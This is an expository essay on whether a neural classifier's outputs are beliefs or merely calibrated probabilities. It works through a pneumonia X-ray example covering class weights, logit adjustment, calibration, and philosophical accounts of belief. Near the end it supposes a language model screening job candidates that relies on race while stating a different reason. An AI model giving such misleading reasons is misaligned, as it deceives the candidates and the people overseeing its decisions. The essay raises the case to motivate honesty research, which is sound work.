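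Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation, the statistical result that unweighted estimates can be more precise than weighted ones. They reject it because the unweighted network did worse than the weighted one when they left its outputs unadjusted. That comparison doesn't rule the explanation out, because the unadjusted outputs estimate the posterior rather than the best weighted report, and so would do badly on the weighted loss however precise they were.

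The results have other limits. Utility is closer to what a doctor cares about than the weighted loss is, but the gains in utility were small or nil in several tasks. The pneumonia figures also depend on few patients, since the test set probably contains only about 55 X-rays labeled as pneumonia. For each run, the researchers used the test images to pick the best result during training, and reported that one. This makes both procedures look better than they are, but it can't explain the pneumonia result, where ex post weighting had the lower loss at every stage of every run.

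The researchers didn't recalibrate the outputs of the weighted networks, so some of the gap may come from miscalibration rather than weaker learning. Fitting a temperature and class offsets to both sets of outputs would help separate the two. The study is a working paper from November 2025, and earlier studies found smaller differences. Autor and colleagues say that three of them found only small effects in earlier research on two-class pneumonia detection. They also cite a 2022 comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues, which concluded that including the costs at all matters more than whether they are included during training or afterwards.

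### Weights that fade during training

Class weights can lose their effect altogether if a network is flexible enough to classify every training example correctly. Suppose a network bases its decision on one measurement, x, and the training set has one healthy X-ray at x = −1 and one X-ray with pneumonia at x = 1. The pneumonia logit minus the healthy logit is a × (x − b), where b is the boundary between the two labels and a is how steeply the difference grows with x. With pneumonia weighted 9 to 1 and a = 5, the loss is lowest when b is about −0.22. The weight moves the boundary toward the healthy X-ray, so the network labels more of the range as pneumonia.

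But the network already classifies both X-rays correctly, so a larger a always lowers the loss, and training keeps increasing it. At a = 50 the best boundary is at about −0.02, close to the midpoint between the two X-rays, where it would be without the weight. When the gaps between logits are large, multiplying the loss by nine has nearly the same effect as requiring an extra ln 9, or 2.2, in the gap for pneumonia. As the gaps grow, that extra 2.2 moves the boundary less.

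Mathematicians had proved something similar for linear networks. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, continued training on cross-entropy moves the classifier's boundary toward the one that is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. That boundary's position depends only on where those examples lie, so weighting the classes or repeating some examples doesn't change it.

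Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary nonlinear networks behave this way. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by a factor, and class weights are one form of it. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each and 17 weightings, ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number.

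On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting but different random starting points. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because each of the 17 differently weighted models was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the random variation. Still, the weighting apparently affected the labels no more than chance differences between runs did.

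One objection is that cats and dogs are easy to tell apart in principle. If every image has a posterior near 0 or 1, even the ideal network would give the same labels under most weightings. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5% of the training labels at random, so that no image's label was certain. The weights still had little effect on the network's predictions, because it could fit the flipped labels too.

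L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights and so keeps the logits from growing without limit, kept some of the effect from fading. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. A residual network still showed an effect after 1,000 passes, but only with batch normalisation. Byrd and Lipton found this unsatisfactory because the influence of a cost then depends on a setting unrelated to costs. A developer who wants missed cases to count nine times as much has no principled way to choose the penalty that produces this.

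Discarding examples did have a lasting effect. When the researchers removed part of one class, the network labelled more test images as the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't restore the balance. This fits the theory, because discarding examples can remove the ones that determine the boundary, while weighting keeps them all.

Later work supports the main finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain it theoretically through the solutions that gradient descent tends to reach. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that when training stops after a finite number of steps, the benefit of the weights depends partly on how they change the distance between the examples and the boundary. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025),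 a small project that repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment, also found that the effect of the weights faded, and that L2 regularisation, but not dropout, restored some of it.

Class weights can still have an effect in ordinary use. Byrd and Lipton tested BERT, a language model, on deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. Its labels took more than 100 passes through the data to settle under the more extreme weights, whereas developers usually stop after three or four. In the chest X-ray experiments by Caplin and colleagues, the weights clearly raised the outputs.

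The fading makes it riskier to correct a weighted network's outputs by formula. Suppose a developer weighted pneumonia 9 to 1 but trained for so long that the weight no longer affects the output of 0.25 for the X-ray with the faint shadow. A hospital that divided the odds by nine would reduce a correct probability to 0.036. The hospital can't tell from the code alone whether the weight still has an effect, so it needs to check the outputs against X-rays with known diagnoses.

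### Shifting and scaling the logits

Researchers who work with rare classes have looked for losses whose effect lasts. Many want to minimise balanced error, the average of the error rates within each class. In the running example, healthy patients are nine times as common as ill ones, so one missed case raises the balanced error as much as nine false alarms. Minimising it therefore gives the same threshold, 0.10, as the doctor's costs.

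*Long-tail learning via logit adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to shift each logit according to how common its class is. One is to subtract the logarithm of each class's frequency after training, which is the same as the shortcut of dividing each output by that frequency and amounts to moving the threshold.

The other way, a form of cost-sensitive retraining, is to add the logarithms to the logits inside the loss and leave them out when using the network. The network learns logits that offset the added logarithms, so if training succeeds, it outputs 0.75 for the X-ray with the faint shadow. Menon and colleagues designed the shift to put more distance between examples of rare classes and the boundary.

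Shifting the logits after training, like correcting for changed class frequencies, requires good probabilities to start with. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls this the calibration assumption. Shifting the logits inside the loss has a different weakness. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021) prove in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* that, for linear classifiers on separable data, the effect of a constant shift fades like that of a class weight, while multiplying the logits by a different factor for each class has a lasting effect.

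The two-X-ray example shows why. Suppose the loss uses only half the gap between the logits when the X-ray shows pneumonia, and the full gap when it doesn't. To get the same low loss on both, the network has to place the boundary twice as far from the pneumonia X-ray as from the healthy one, at −1/3. The boundary stays there as the gaps grow, because the loss halves the gap for the pneumonia X-ray however large it is.

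Kini and colleagues also found a drawback to scaling. When all the logits are zero, as they may be at the start of training, halving the gap for pneumonia has the same effect on the first step as halving its class weight, so the rare class loses influence at first. Their loss therefore combines a shift, which helps early in training, with a scaling factor, which keeps the boundary in place later. In simulations with 100 examples, 10 of them from the rare class, scaling gave a lower balanced error than shifting once the classifier could fit every example.

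*A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (2024) reports that correcting the outputs after training adds about four percentage points of balanced accuracy, even for networks already trained with class weights. If the weights had taken full effect, correcting the outputs as well would compensate for class rarity twice and should lower balanced accuracy. The gain suggests that the weights' effect had partly faded, although the survey doesn't offer this explanation. It does call the correction redundant when the loss already includes a shift.

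### When moving the threshold is enough

To predict whether moving the threshold will be enough or the network has to learn more, Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the excess cost of the network's decisions, compared with decisions based on the true posterior, into two parts. One part comes from miscalibration and the other from grouping loss, which is the variation in true risk among patients with the same score.

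The part due to miscalibration is easy to calculate. Let r be the true rate of illness among patients with a given score, and t the threshold from the cost rule. If the score leads the doctor to the wrong decision for this group, the extra cost per patient is

(C(false alarm) + C(missed case)) × |r − t|

and otherwise it is zero. For the overconfident network that gave 0.10 instead of 0.25, with a missed case as bad as five false alarms, the extra cost of sending the patient home was 6 × (0.25 − 1/6), or half a false alarm.

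If the true rate never falls as the score rises, moving the threshold to the raw score where the true rate reaches t removes this part completely. Elkan advises this for naive Bayes. If the network doubles the gap between the logits, a true risk of 1/6 (odds of 1 to 5) becomes a raw score of about 0.04 (odds of 1 to 25). Treating everyone above 0.04 then leads to the same decisions as recalibrating the outputs and treating everyone above 1/6. Both methods need labelled examples, but recalibration also works when the true rate sometimes falls as the score rises.

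Neither method reduces the part due to grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues can't calculate this part from the amount of grouping loss alone, because it also depends on whether the patients who share a score lie on both sides of the threshold. They prove lower and upper bounds for it instead. If V is the variance of the true risks among patients with the same score, the extra cost per patient is at most

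½ × (C(false alarm) + C(missed case)) × (√(V + (r − t)²) − |r − t|)

This is largest when r equals t, so grouping loss is most dangerous for patients whose average risk is close to the threshold.

We can check this with the three kinds of X-ray. The model trained on ordinary cross-entropy merges posteriors of 0.01 and 0.20, so V is about 0.009 and r is 0.105, very close to the threshold of 0.10. The bound is 0.451 false alarms per patient, and the actual extra cost is 0.45. The retrained model has more grouping loss but is better for the doctor. It merges 0.20 and 0.70, so V is about 0.063, seven times as large, but the extra cost is zero because both kinds lie above the threshold and she should treat all of these patients.

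Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their estimates on hate-speech detection, using six pretrained language models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. Their estimate of the excess cost due to miscalibration explained 88% of the variation in how much recalibration improved the decisions. Ordinary measures such as expected calibration error predicted this improvement poorly, because a badly calibrated score does no harm if it falls on the right side of the threshold. The estimate of the total excess cost explained 83% of the variation in the gain from fine-tuning, which here meant retraining only the model's last layer.

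Isotonic regression improved decisions more than the newer and more elaborate recalibration methods. Larger gains required methods that use the input as well as the score, such as fine-tuning or training a second model on both. One of these took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. The researchers also propose a faster method that divides the inputs into regions and recalibrates the score within each.

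A developer can use these results to judge when a network needs to learn more, but not whether to put the costs in its loss. The methods were meant to improve the probabilities, and the decisions still came from applying the cost threshold to them. A network that learned to separate all three kinds of X-ray under ordinary cross-entropy would serve the doctor as well as the retrained one.

### Costs in what a network distinguishes

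The formula for class weights removes the effect of the costs on the output, but it can't undo their effect on which inputs share an output. The table compares the two models from the three-kind example after the developer corrects the retrained model's outputs for the 9 to 1 weight.

| True posterior | Ordinary training | Retrained on the costs, then corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.01 |
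| 0.20 | 0.105 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Both sets of outputs are perfectly calibrated. Yet an X-ray with a posterior of 0.20 gets 0.105 from one model and 0.45 from the other, only because the developer used different costs in training. A doctor whose costs differ can't correct this. If she thinks the two errors are equally bad, her threshold is 0.50. With the first model, she treats only patients with the third kind of X-ray and expects 0.01 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.51 errors. The corrected outputs of the retrained model are all below 0.50, so she treats nobody and expects 0.91 errors.

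This is a problem for the belief reading, which requires an output that doesn't depend on how harmful errors are. Someone could reply that the harm errors cause also affects what evidence people gather. A doctor who is very afraid of missing pneumonia may order a test that separates patients with almost no risk from those with some, and skip one that separates moderate from high risk. Her fear determines which evidence she has, but her estimate of the risk given that evidence can still be unbiased. In the same way, 0.45 is the correct probability given everything the retrained model distinguishes.

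The reply is compatible with a weaker version of the belief reading, in which the output is a probability given what the network has learned to distinguish. Autor and colleagues similarly define what a network has learned as the true class frequencies among inputs with the same output. This definition separates the reported probability from the information behind it, even when the outputs are miscalibrated, but it doesn't make that information independent of the loss.

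Ordinary cross-entropy also gives some thresholds more weight than others. The classifier trained with it merged the first two kinds of X-ray because that grouping gave a lower loss under those weights, which led to worse decisions for a doctor with a threshold of 0.10.

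## What a belief needs beyond matching frequencies

A number can match frequencies without being anyone's belief. Doctors can work out from past patients how likely flu is after a positive test, but nobody thinks the test strip believes the patient has flu. Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers*, recommend treating a classifier's output like such a test result. They deny that anyone can reliably interpret the outputs of deep networks as a rational agent's degrees of belief. Their method uses labelled examples the network did not train on to calculate the probability of each class given the output. The user then makes decisions with that probability instead of the raw output.

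If the raw output is already close to the right probability, the method returns nearly the same number, as Dyrland and colleagues acknowledge. The method's success is therefore compatible with reading the output as a belief. The claim that an output is only a score needs other arguments, one of which concerns inputs unlike anything in the training data.

### Near-certainty far from the training data

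Many image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that scaling up almost any input far enough makes these networks assign it a confidence close to 1. For an image, scaling up means multiplying every pixel value by the same number.

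As long as the same units stay active, each logit is a linear function of the input, so equal steps in one direction change it by equal amounts. The inputs that share a pattern of active units form a convex region (a shape without dents), and a network has only finitely many of these regions. A straight line can't leave a convex region and enter it again, so an input moving outward along a line crosses a limited number of boundaries and then stays in one region however far it goes. In that region, every logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-rising logit and the others grows without limit, so the softmax output for its class approaches 1. The proof requires only the weak condition that no two classes have identical weights within a region.

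Suppose a network's only input is the brightness of a shadow, which runs from 0 to 10 in the training data. In the outermost region, the pneumonia logit minus the other logit is 0.5 × brightness − 2. At a brightness of 10, the gap is 3 and the output for pneumonia is 0.95. At 20, the gap is 8 and the output is 0.9997, although the network never trained on a shadow that bright. Temperature scaling only moves the problem to brighter shadows. With T = 2, the output at 20 falls to 0.98, but at 36 it is 0.9997 again.

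Some classifiers behave differently. A radial basis function network computes each logit as a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps fade with distance, so when an input is far from all the examples, the logits are close to zero and the output is nearly uniform.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to real images. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger factors until a network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the images.

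Without scaling, the same network's average confidence was 0.95 on ordinary test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed noise. None of its ten classes was right for the house numbers or the noise. The network's confidence fell on these unfamiliar images but stayed far above the 0.10 that a uniform output would give.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give uniform outputs on noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. This cut average confidence on images of house numbers to 0.26 without raising the error rate on ordinary images. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which look more like the training images, confidence stayed at 0.76.

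*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) partly fixes overconfidence far from the training data by replacing the single setting of the last layer's weights with a bell curve of plausible settings and averaging the outputs. Far from the data, the average gap between the two classes' logits grows in proportion to distance, but so does its standard deviation across the settings. If the average gap equals the standard deviation, about 84% of the settings strongly favour one class and 16% the other, so the averaged output approaches about 0.84 instead of 1.

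That is still too confident for an input that resembles nothing in the training set. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds infinitely many ReLU features, so the variance of the gap grows with the cube of the distance from the training data instead of its square. The standard deviation then grows faster than the average gap, and the output approaches an even split.

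Ordinary networks may also do better in practice than the theorem suggests. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often approach a constant close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing any input. For a network trained with cross-entropy in the running example, that best prediction would be 0.10, the base rate of pneumonia. This finding is consistent with Hein and colleagues' theorem, because "often" allows exceptions and the theorem concerns inputs scaled up without limit.

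A defender of the belief reading can reply that people are also confidently wrong about unfamiliar things. A better reply is that a posterior is defined relative to a population, and an image of pure noise never occurs in a population of X-rays. Such an image contributes nothing to the expected loss, so the argument from proper losses doesn't imply any particular output for it. On this reply, the output can be a belief about ordinary X-rays and have no meaning for noise.

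The problem with this reply is that the output doesn't show when it has stopped being meaningful. A radiologist who opened a corrupted file would say that it wasn't an X-ray, but a two-class network has to divide its output between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", whatever the file contains. Even the uniform output that Hein and colleagues ask for could mislead a doctor. If she treats patients whose probability of pneumonia is above 0.10, an output of 0.50 would lead her to treat someone because of a damaged file.

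### A balanced case or a lack of evidence

An output of 0.50 can also be hard to interpret for a genuine X-ray. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) ask whether a uniform output means that all the answers are plausible or that nobody should trust the prediction. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric. It comes from the data, and more training won't remove it. The second kind, epistemic uncertainty, comes from the limits of the model.

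Two ensembles show the difference. An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, often from different random starting points, so that a developer can average their outputs. Suppose each ensemble has ten networks and gives the same X-ray an average output of 0.50 for pneumonia.

| Ensemble | Outputs of the ten networks | Average output | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the ten outputs |
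|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0.50 from all ten | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Split | 0.02 from five, 0.98 from five | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.098 |

Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives a measure of disagreement, which is zero for the unanimous ensemble and 0.595 for the split one. The unanimous networks have probably found an image that is common among both ill and healthy patients. The split networks have learned different rules that happen to disagree here. (Unanimity isn't proof of ambiguity, since networks with the same training data can share a mistake.)

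The difference matters only if the doctor can wait. If she must act now, treating has an expected loss of 0.5 false alarms in both cases, and sending the patient home has an expected loss of 4.5. If she can wait and the image is ambiguous, she needs another kind of test, such as a blood test. If the networks disagree, a radiologist may be able to settle the question from the same image.

The amount of evidence behind a probability also affects how much a new case should change it, and the probability alone doesn't show that amount. Suppose one classifier was trained on two X-rays of some kind, one of them from an ill patient, and another on a thousand, 500 of them from ill patients. If both use a simple Bayesian rule that starts from a uniform prior, each gives the next X-ray of that kind a 0.50 probability of illness. If that patient turns out to be ill, the first classifier's estimate rises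 to 0.60 and the second's to 0.5005.

On its own, this argument would rule out too much, because a person's degree of belief in a single claim is also just one number. If she thinks a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, we can't tell from that number whether she has tossed it a thousand times or never seen it before. We can tell from her other beliefs, such as what she expects after ten heads in a row. So the lack of a second number doesn't stop 0.50 from being a belief.

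But the reply relies on those other beliefs, and a classifier doesn't output anything comparable. Its weights are fixed, and its outputs concern only the image it is given. The disagreement in the split ensemble appears only when the ten networks are compared, and a user who had just one of them would see 0.02 or 0.98. According to Baan and colleagues, this is because standard training selects a single function from inputs to probabilities and doesn't represent uncertainty about whether that function is the right one.

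A developer could report an interval instead of a single number, as Höltgen (2026) suggests in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* for cases where several methods disagree. He counts a set of intervals as calibrated if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. The developer could then report 0.02 to 0.98 for the split ensemble and 0.50 to 0.50 for the unanimous one. But intervals from 0 to 1 always pass this test, so users also have to ask for narrow intervals.

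### The disease, the label or the network's mistake

A belief is about something, and it isn't obvious what an output of 0.25 for pneumonia is about. It could be the chance that the patient has the disease, the share of radiologists who would label the X-ray "pneumonia", or the chance that the network's top answer, "no pneumonia", is wrong.

Suppose laboratory tests find pneumonia in 25% of patients with a certain kind of X-ray, but only 10 out of 100 radiologists would call such an image pneumonia. The best value for a network's "pneumonia" output then depends on how the training images were labelled. It is 0.25 if the labels came from the laboratory, 0.10 if one randomly chosen radiologist labelled each image, and zero if the developer recorded the majority opinion of the 100 radiologists.

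In ChestX-ray14, an X-ray dataset that researchers use, a computer program produced the labels. A network that learned them perfectly would therefore give the probability that the program would assign a given label. A doctor can treat that as the probability of disease only to the extent that the program's labels are correct.

Baan and colleagues focus on the other ambiguity, between variation in people's labels and errors by the model. They find it even in standard explanations of calibration. When researchers write that an event with 70% probability should occur 70% of the time, the event could be either that the input belongs to the class or that the model's answer is correct. The usual test of confidence pools many inputs, but a test against people's labels must compare the output with the spread of labels for each input.

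One number can serve both purposes if training succeeds completely. If 0.75 is the true share of "no pneumonia" labels for an image, it is also the chance that the answer "no pneumonia" will match a randomly chosen label. When the network is imperfect, a number can serve one purpose and fail the other. Suppose every radiologist would recognise a rare type of shadow as pneumonia, but the network has seen too few examples and outputs 0.50. The number is useful as a warning that the network may be wrong, but it is badly wrong as a description of what radiologists would say.

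Baan and colleagues recommend using the output to represent variation in labels and a separate tool for errors, such as a second model that predicts when the first will fail. They also warn that a single distribution of labels may not describe any group of people. If half the radiologists always call the faint shadow pneumonia and the other half never do, a network that outputs 0.50 has the right average, but no radiologist is undecided.

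We can answer this argument with the training record, which shows what the labels were and therefore what the loss rewarded the network for predicting. People's beliefs may similarly depend on outside facts, since some philosophers hold that a person's surroundings partly determine what her words refer to. So the output can be about something definite, but that may be a labelling program's verdict rather than the disease the doctor wanted to know about. Testing the outputs against labels from the same source would not reveal the difference.

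### Two accounts of belief

None of these three arguments proves that the output can't be a belief. Whether it is one depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

On an interpretive account, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it, together with suitable aims, helps to predict what it does. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe a version common in economics, in which degrees of belief are formal constructs that an observer derives from an agent's choices. On a representational account, which they call mentalist, a degree of belief is a real internal state that helps to cause behaviour. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually have the mentalist account in mind, because they hope to learn how the models work.

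The interpretive account is hard to apply to a bare image classifier, whose only behaviour is to return numbers. We could predict an output of 0.25 by attributing to the classifier a belief of 0.25 and an aim of minimising cross-entropy. But the as-if theorem of Caplin and colleagues implies that we could do the same for any calibrated network, even one that ignores the image, so calling the output a belief predicts nothing beyond the output itself.

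Attributing a belief to the network is more useful for predicting choices when a hospital connects the network to a program that applies the cost rule. The combined system treats the patient with the faint shadow if the hospital counts a missed case as nine or five times as bad as a false alarm, and sends him home if it counts the two as equally bad. We can predict all three choices by attributing a single belief of 0.25 to the system. We could predict them just as well by following the arithmetic, so this is a weak reason to speak of belief, but it is at least the kind of evidence that an interpretive account requires.

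Under the representational account, a belief requires more than useful prediction. Keeling and Street point out that information inside a model about which claims are true could come from states that aren't beliefs, such as desires that happen to correlate with the truth. They also distinguish measuring a model's confidence from eliciting calibrated numbers from it. A model could produce such numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person, for example.

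They also discuss temperature, because users of language models can change it freely, and a number that depends on the user's setting can't simply be the model's own degree of belief. They suggest using the training temperature, normally 1. This is awkward for the overconfident X-ray network, which outputs 0.10 at T = 1 and gives the accurate 0.25 only when the hospital sets T to 2. If the training temperature reveals the network's own belief, that belief is the inaccurate 0.10, and the accurate probability belongs to the hospital.

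### Four tests for an image classifier

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a more detailed version of the representational account, with four criteria for deciding whether something inside a large language model is belief-like. It should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in the way beliefs are used. Each criterion can be met to varying degrees.

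Researchers look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on it. If an experimenter pays a person according to a strictly proper loss, the person expects to earn the most by stating her real degree of belief. A language model or an image classifier can't receive the payment, and there is no reason to think it would want it. Cross-entropy shaped the classifier's weights during training, but the trained network has nothing to gain from a good report.

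Their criteria are for language models, but we can apply them to an image classifier by treating its logits and softmax output as the candidate belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition requires a system's degrees of belief to score well under a strictly proper loss on questions where we would expect the system to do well. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we start by assuming that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. A good X-ray classifier meets the condition on images like those it was trained on, and its failure on noise doesn't count against it.

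Accuracy can't show which fact a representation tracks. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes, small models that other researchers trained to tell whether a sentence was true from a language model's internal state. The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. An X-ray classifier could similarly respond to a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on films of very ill patients.

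Degrees of belief should be coherent, meaning that they should obey the laws of probability. Softmax outputs automatically sum to one, whatever the logits are. They also give consistent probabilities for combinations of classes. If a network gives 0.2 to one infection and 0.3 to another, and no patient can have both labels, the probability of either infection is 0.5. But the user does this addition, and the outputs can't be used to work out the probability of a claim outside the network's list of classes, such as "the patient has pneumonia and will recover without treatment". Herrmann and Levinstein want a belief-like representation to cover logical combinations of claims, and a classifier's outputs cover very few.

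A better test of coherence is whether inputs with the same content get the same output. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for the same degree of belief in "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". For an X-ray classifier, the equivalent might be giving similar outputs for a film and a slightly brighter copy. Softmax doesn't guarantee this, so a classifier could fail the test.

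Hein and colleagues ran a harsh test of this kind. They altered CIFAR-10 test images to mislead the network, changing each pixel by at most a tenth of its full range. The ordinary network's average confidence on the altered images rounded to 1.000, compared with 0.95 on the originals. This shows that the output can depend on details that have little to do with what is in the picture. It doesn't show how the network responds to ordinary variation, because they chose the changes to fool it.

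Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the representation work across different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence that language models fall short of this, since the internal direction that separates true sentences from false ones seems to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. An image classifier does better in one respect, because its pneumonia output is in the same place for every image. Guo and colleagues also found that different classes needed nearly the same rescaling, so one way of reading the outputs worked for all of them. But if a second hospital's blurrier images need a different temperature, the same output stands for different risks in the two hospitals, and the classifier is uniform only within each hospital's population.

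Herrmann and Levinstein don't add a criterion about how beliefs change over time, because they think that philosophers agree less about such requirements and that the methods for testing them are immature. So a classifier doesn't fail their test just because it leaves all updating to its user.

A belief should help determine what the system does. Researchers can test this by changing the representation and observing how the system's behavior changes, if at all. In one experiment that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, researchers asked a language model whether a statement was true. They then altered the internal activity that seemed to encode the statement's truth and checked whether the model's answers got worse.

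In a similar experiment on the classifier, changing a softmax output from 0.25 to 0.05 would have no effect within the network, because softmax is its last step. No part of the network combines the output with a goal. The training procedure used the output to calculate the loss and adjust the weights, but that use ended with training. Changing the logits would change the output, but only because softmax converts logits into outputs.

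The result is different when the network is combined with a decision rule. With a threshold of 0.10, changing the output from 0.25 to 0.05 would send the patient home. The rule also determines how much the exact number matters. Software that reports only the class with the larger output would give the same answer for 0.25 and 0.05, because both are below 0.5. If a program instead set a different threshold for each patient, according to his age and the side effects he risks, almost any change in the output could alter someone's treatment. The size of the number would then play the part that a degree of belief plays in a person's decisions.

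A critic could object that this makes belief too easy to create, since one line of code turns a score into a belief. But the criteria are matters of degree, so the added code need only move the system somewhat closer to meeting them. The system would still have beliefs about only one question, with no way to combine them with other claims. Any belief would also belong to the combined system of network and added code. Adding the code doesn't change the network's weights, so we have no reason to say that the network itself has started to believe anything.

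### Probabilities that need no believer

Höltgen separates probability from belief altogether. He argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, in which someone reduces a situation to a simplified description and a function turns that description into a number. For the patient with the faint shadow, the description is a grid of pixels and the function is the network. A method that also used his age and temperature might give 0.40 instead of 0.25. Höltgen holds that neither number is the patient's true probability, because no such thing exists.

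He extends this to games of chance. We give each number on a roulette wheel the same probability because we describe the wheel as fair and ignore how the ball is moving. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used a more detailed description to predict roulette better. The equal probabilities look objective only because they are so hard to improve on.

Some of these numbers are useful because they are calibrated, a term Höltgen defines more broadly than usual. Predictions are calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur, even if the predictions differ from one event to another. Suppose a network gives 0.25 to each of 1,000 patients, and 250 of them turn out to be ill. If missing an ill patient is as bad as nine false alarms, the doctor can work out beforehand that treating everyone will cause 750 false alarms and that sending everyone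 home will be as bad as 2,250. She doesn't need to know which patients are ill, or whether any of them had a true probability of 0.25.

This works only if the stakes are the same for every case in the set. Suppose a missed case is as bad as nine false alarms among the 500 younger patients but 19 among the 500 older ones. If the outputs predict 125 ill patients in each group, the expected harm of sending everyone home equals 3,500 false alarms. If 25 of the younger patients and 225 of the older ones are actually ill, the total is still 250, but the harm equals 4,500 false alarms. Höltgen proves that expected harm matches actual harm when the predictions are calibrated on each set of cases with equal stakes, which here means each age group separately.

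He also explains why past calibration is a reason to expect future calibration. Suppose a method's predictions were too high by 0.2 on average in a large population. His bound implies that at most 0.4% of possible 500-case samples would show an average error below 0.05. A hospital that finds a small error in a sample of that size can therefore be fairly confident about the rest of the population. The argument doesn't cover images from outside that population, such as the noise images or images from a new scanner.

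Höltgen states that probabilities don't require beliefs. A simple machine could take measurements, calculate probabilities and use them to make good decisions, but it would be implausible to say it had degrees of belief. His account therefore gives a fourth way to read the 0.25, as a real probability that nobody has to believe. However, the account requires little for a prediction to count as a probability. It doesn't specify which predictions qualify, so in practice it relies almost entirely on calibration. Höltgen also accepts that calibration isn't enough, since always predicting the base rate would achieve it.

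On this account, the doctor needs to know whether the outputs are calibrated on the groups of patients she cares about, and whether they distinguish patients who need different treatment. She can largely ignore the question of whether the outputs are beliefs, because calling them beliefs wouldn't help her decide in either case. Höltgen is more cautious about rare and very serious decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer. A handful of such cases is too few for anyone to count on calibration, and he suggests that avoiding risk may be more sensible.

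His account doesn't remove the question of belief for researchers who want to know whether a system is honest. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a language model that interviews job candidates and explains its recommendations. It might rely on a candidate's race while giving some other reason, and calibrated predictions about the candidates wouldn't expose this. To detect it, researchers need to compare what the model states with what it represents internally, which requires an account of when an internal state is belief-like.

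An ordinary X-ray classifier outputs a score without reasons. Attributing a belief to it, separate from that score, would become useful if researchers found a better estimate of the patient's risk in an earlier layer and showed that later layers used it. They could then ask why the output differed from that estimate. Until someone finds such a state in a particular network, attributing a separate belief to it explains nothing that the output, its calibration record and the attached decision rule don't already explain.
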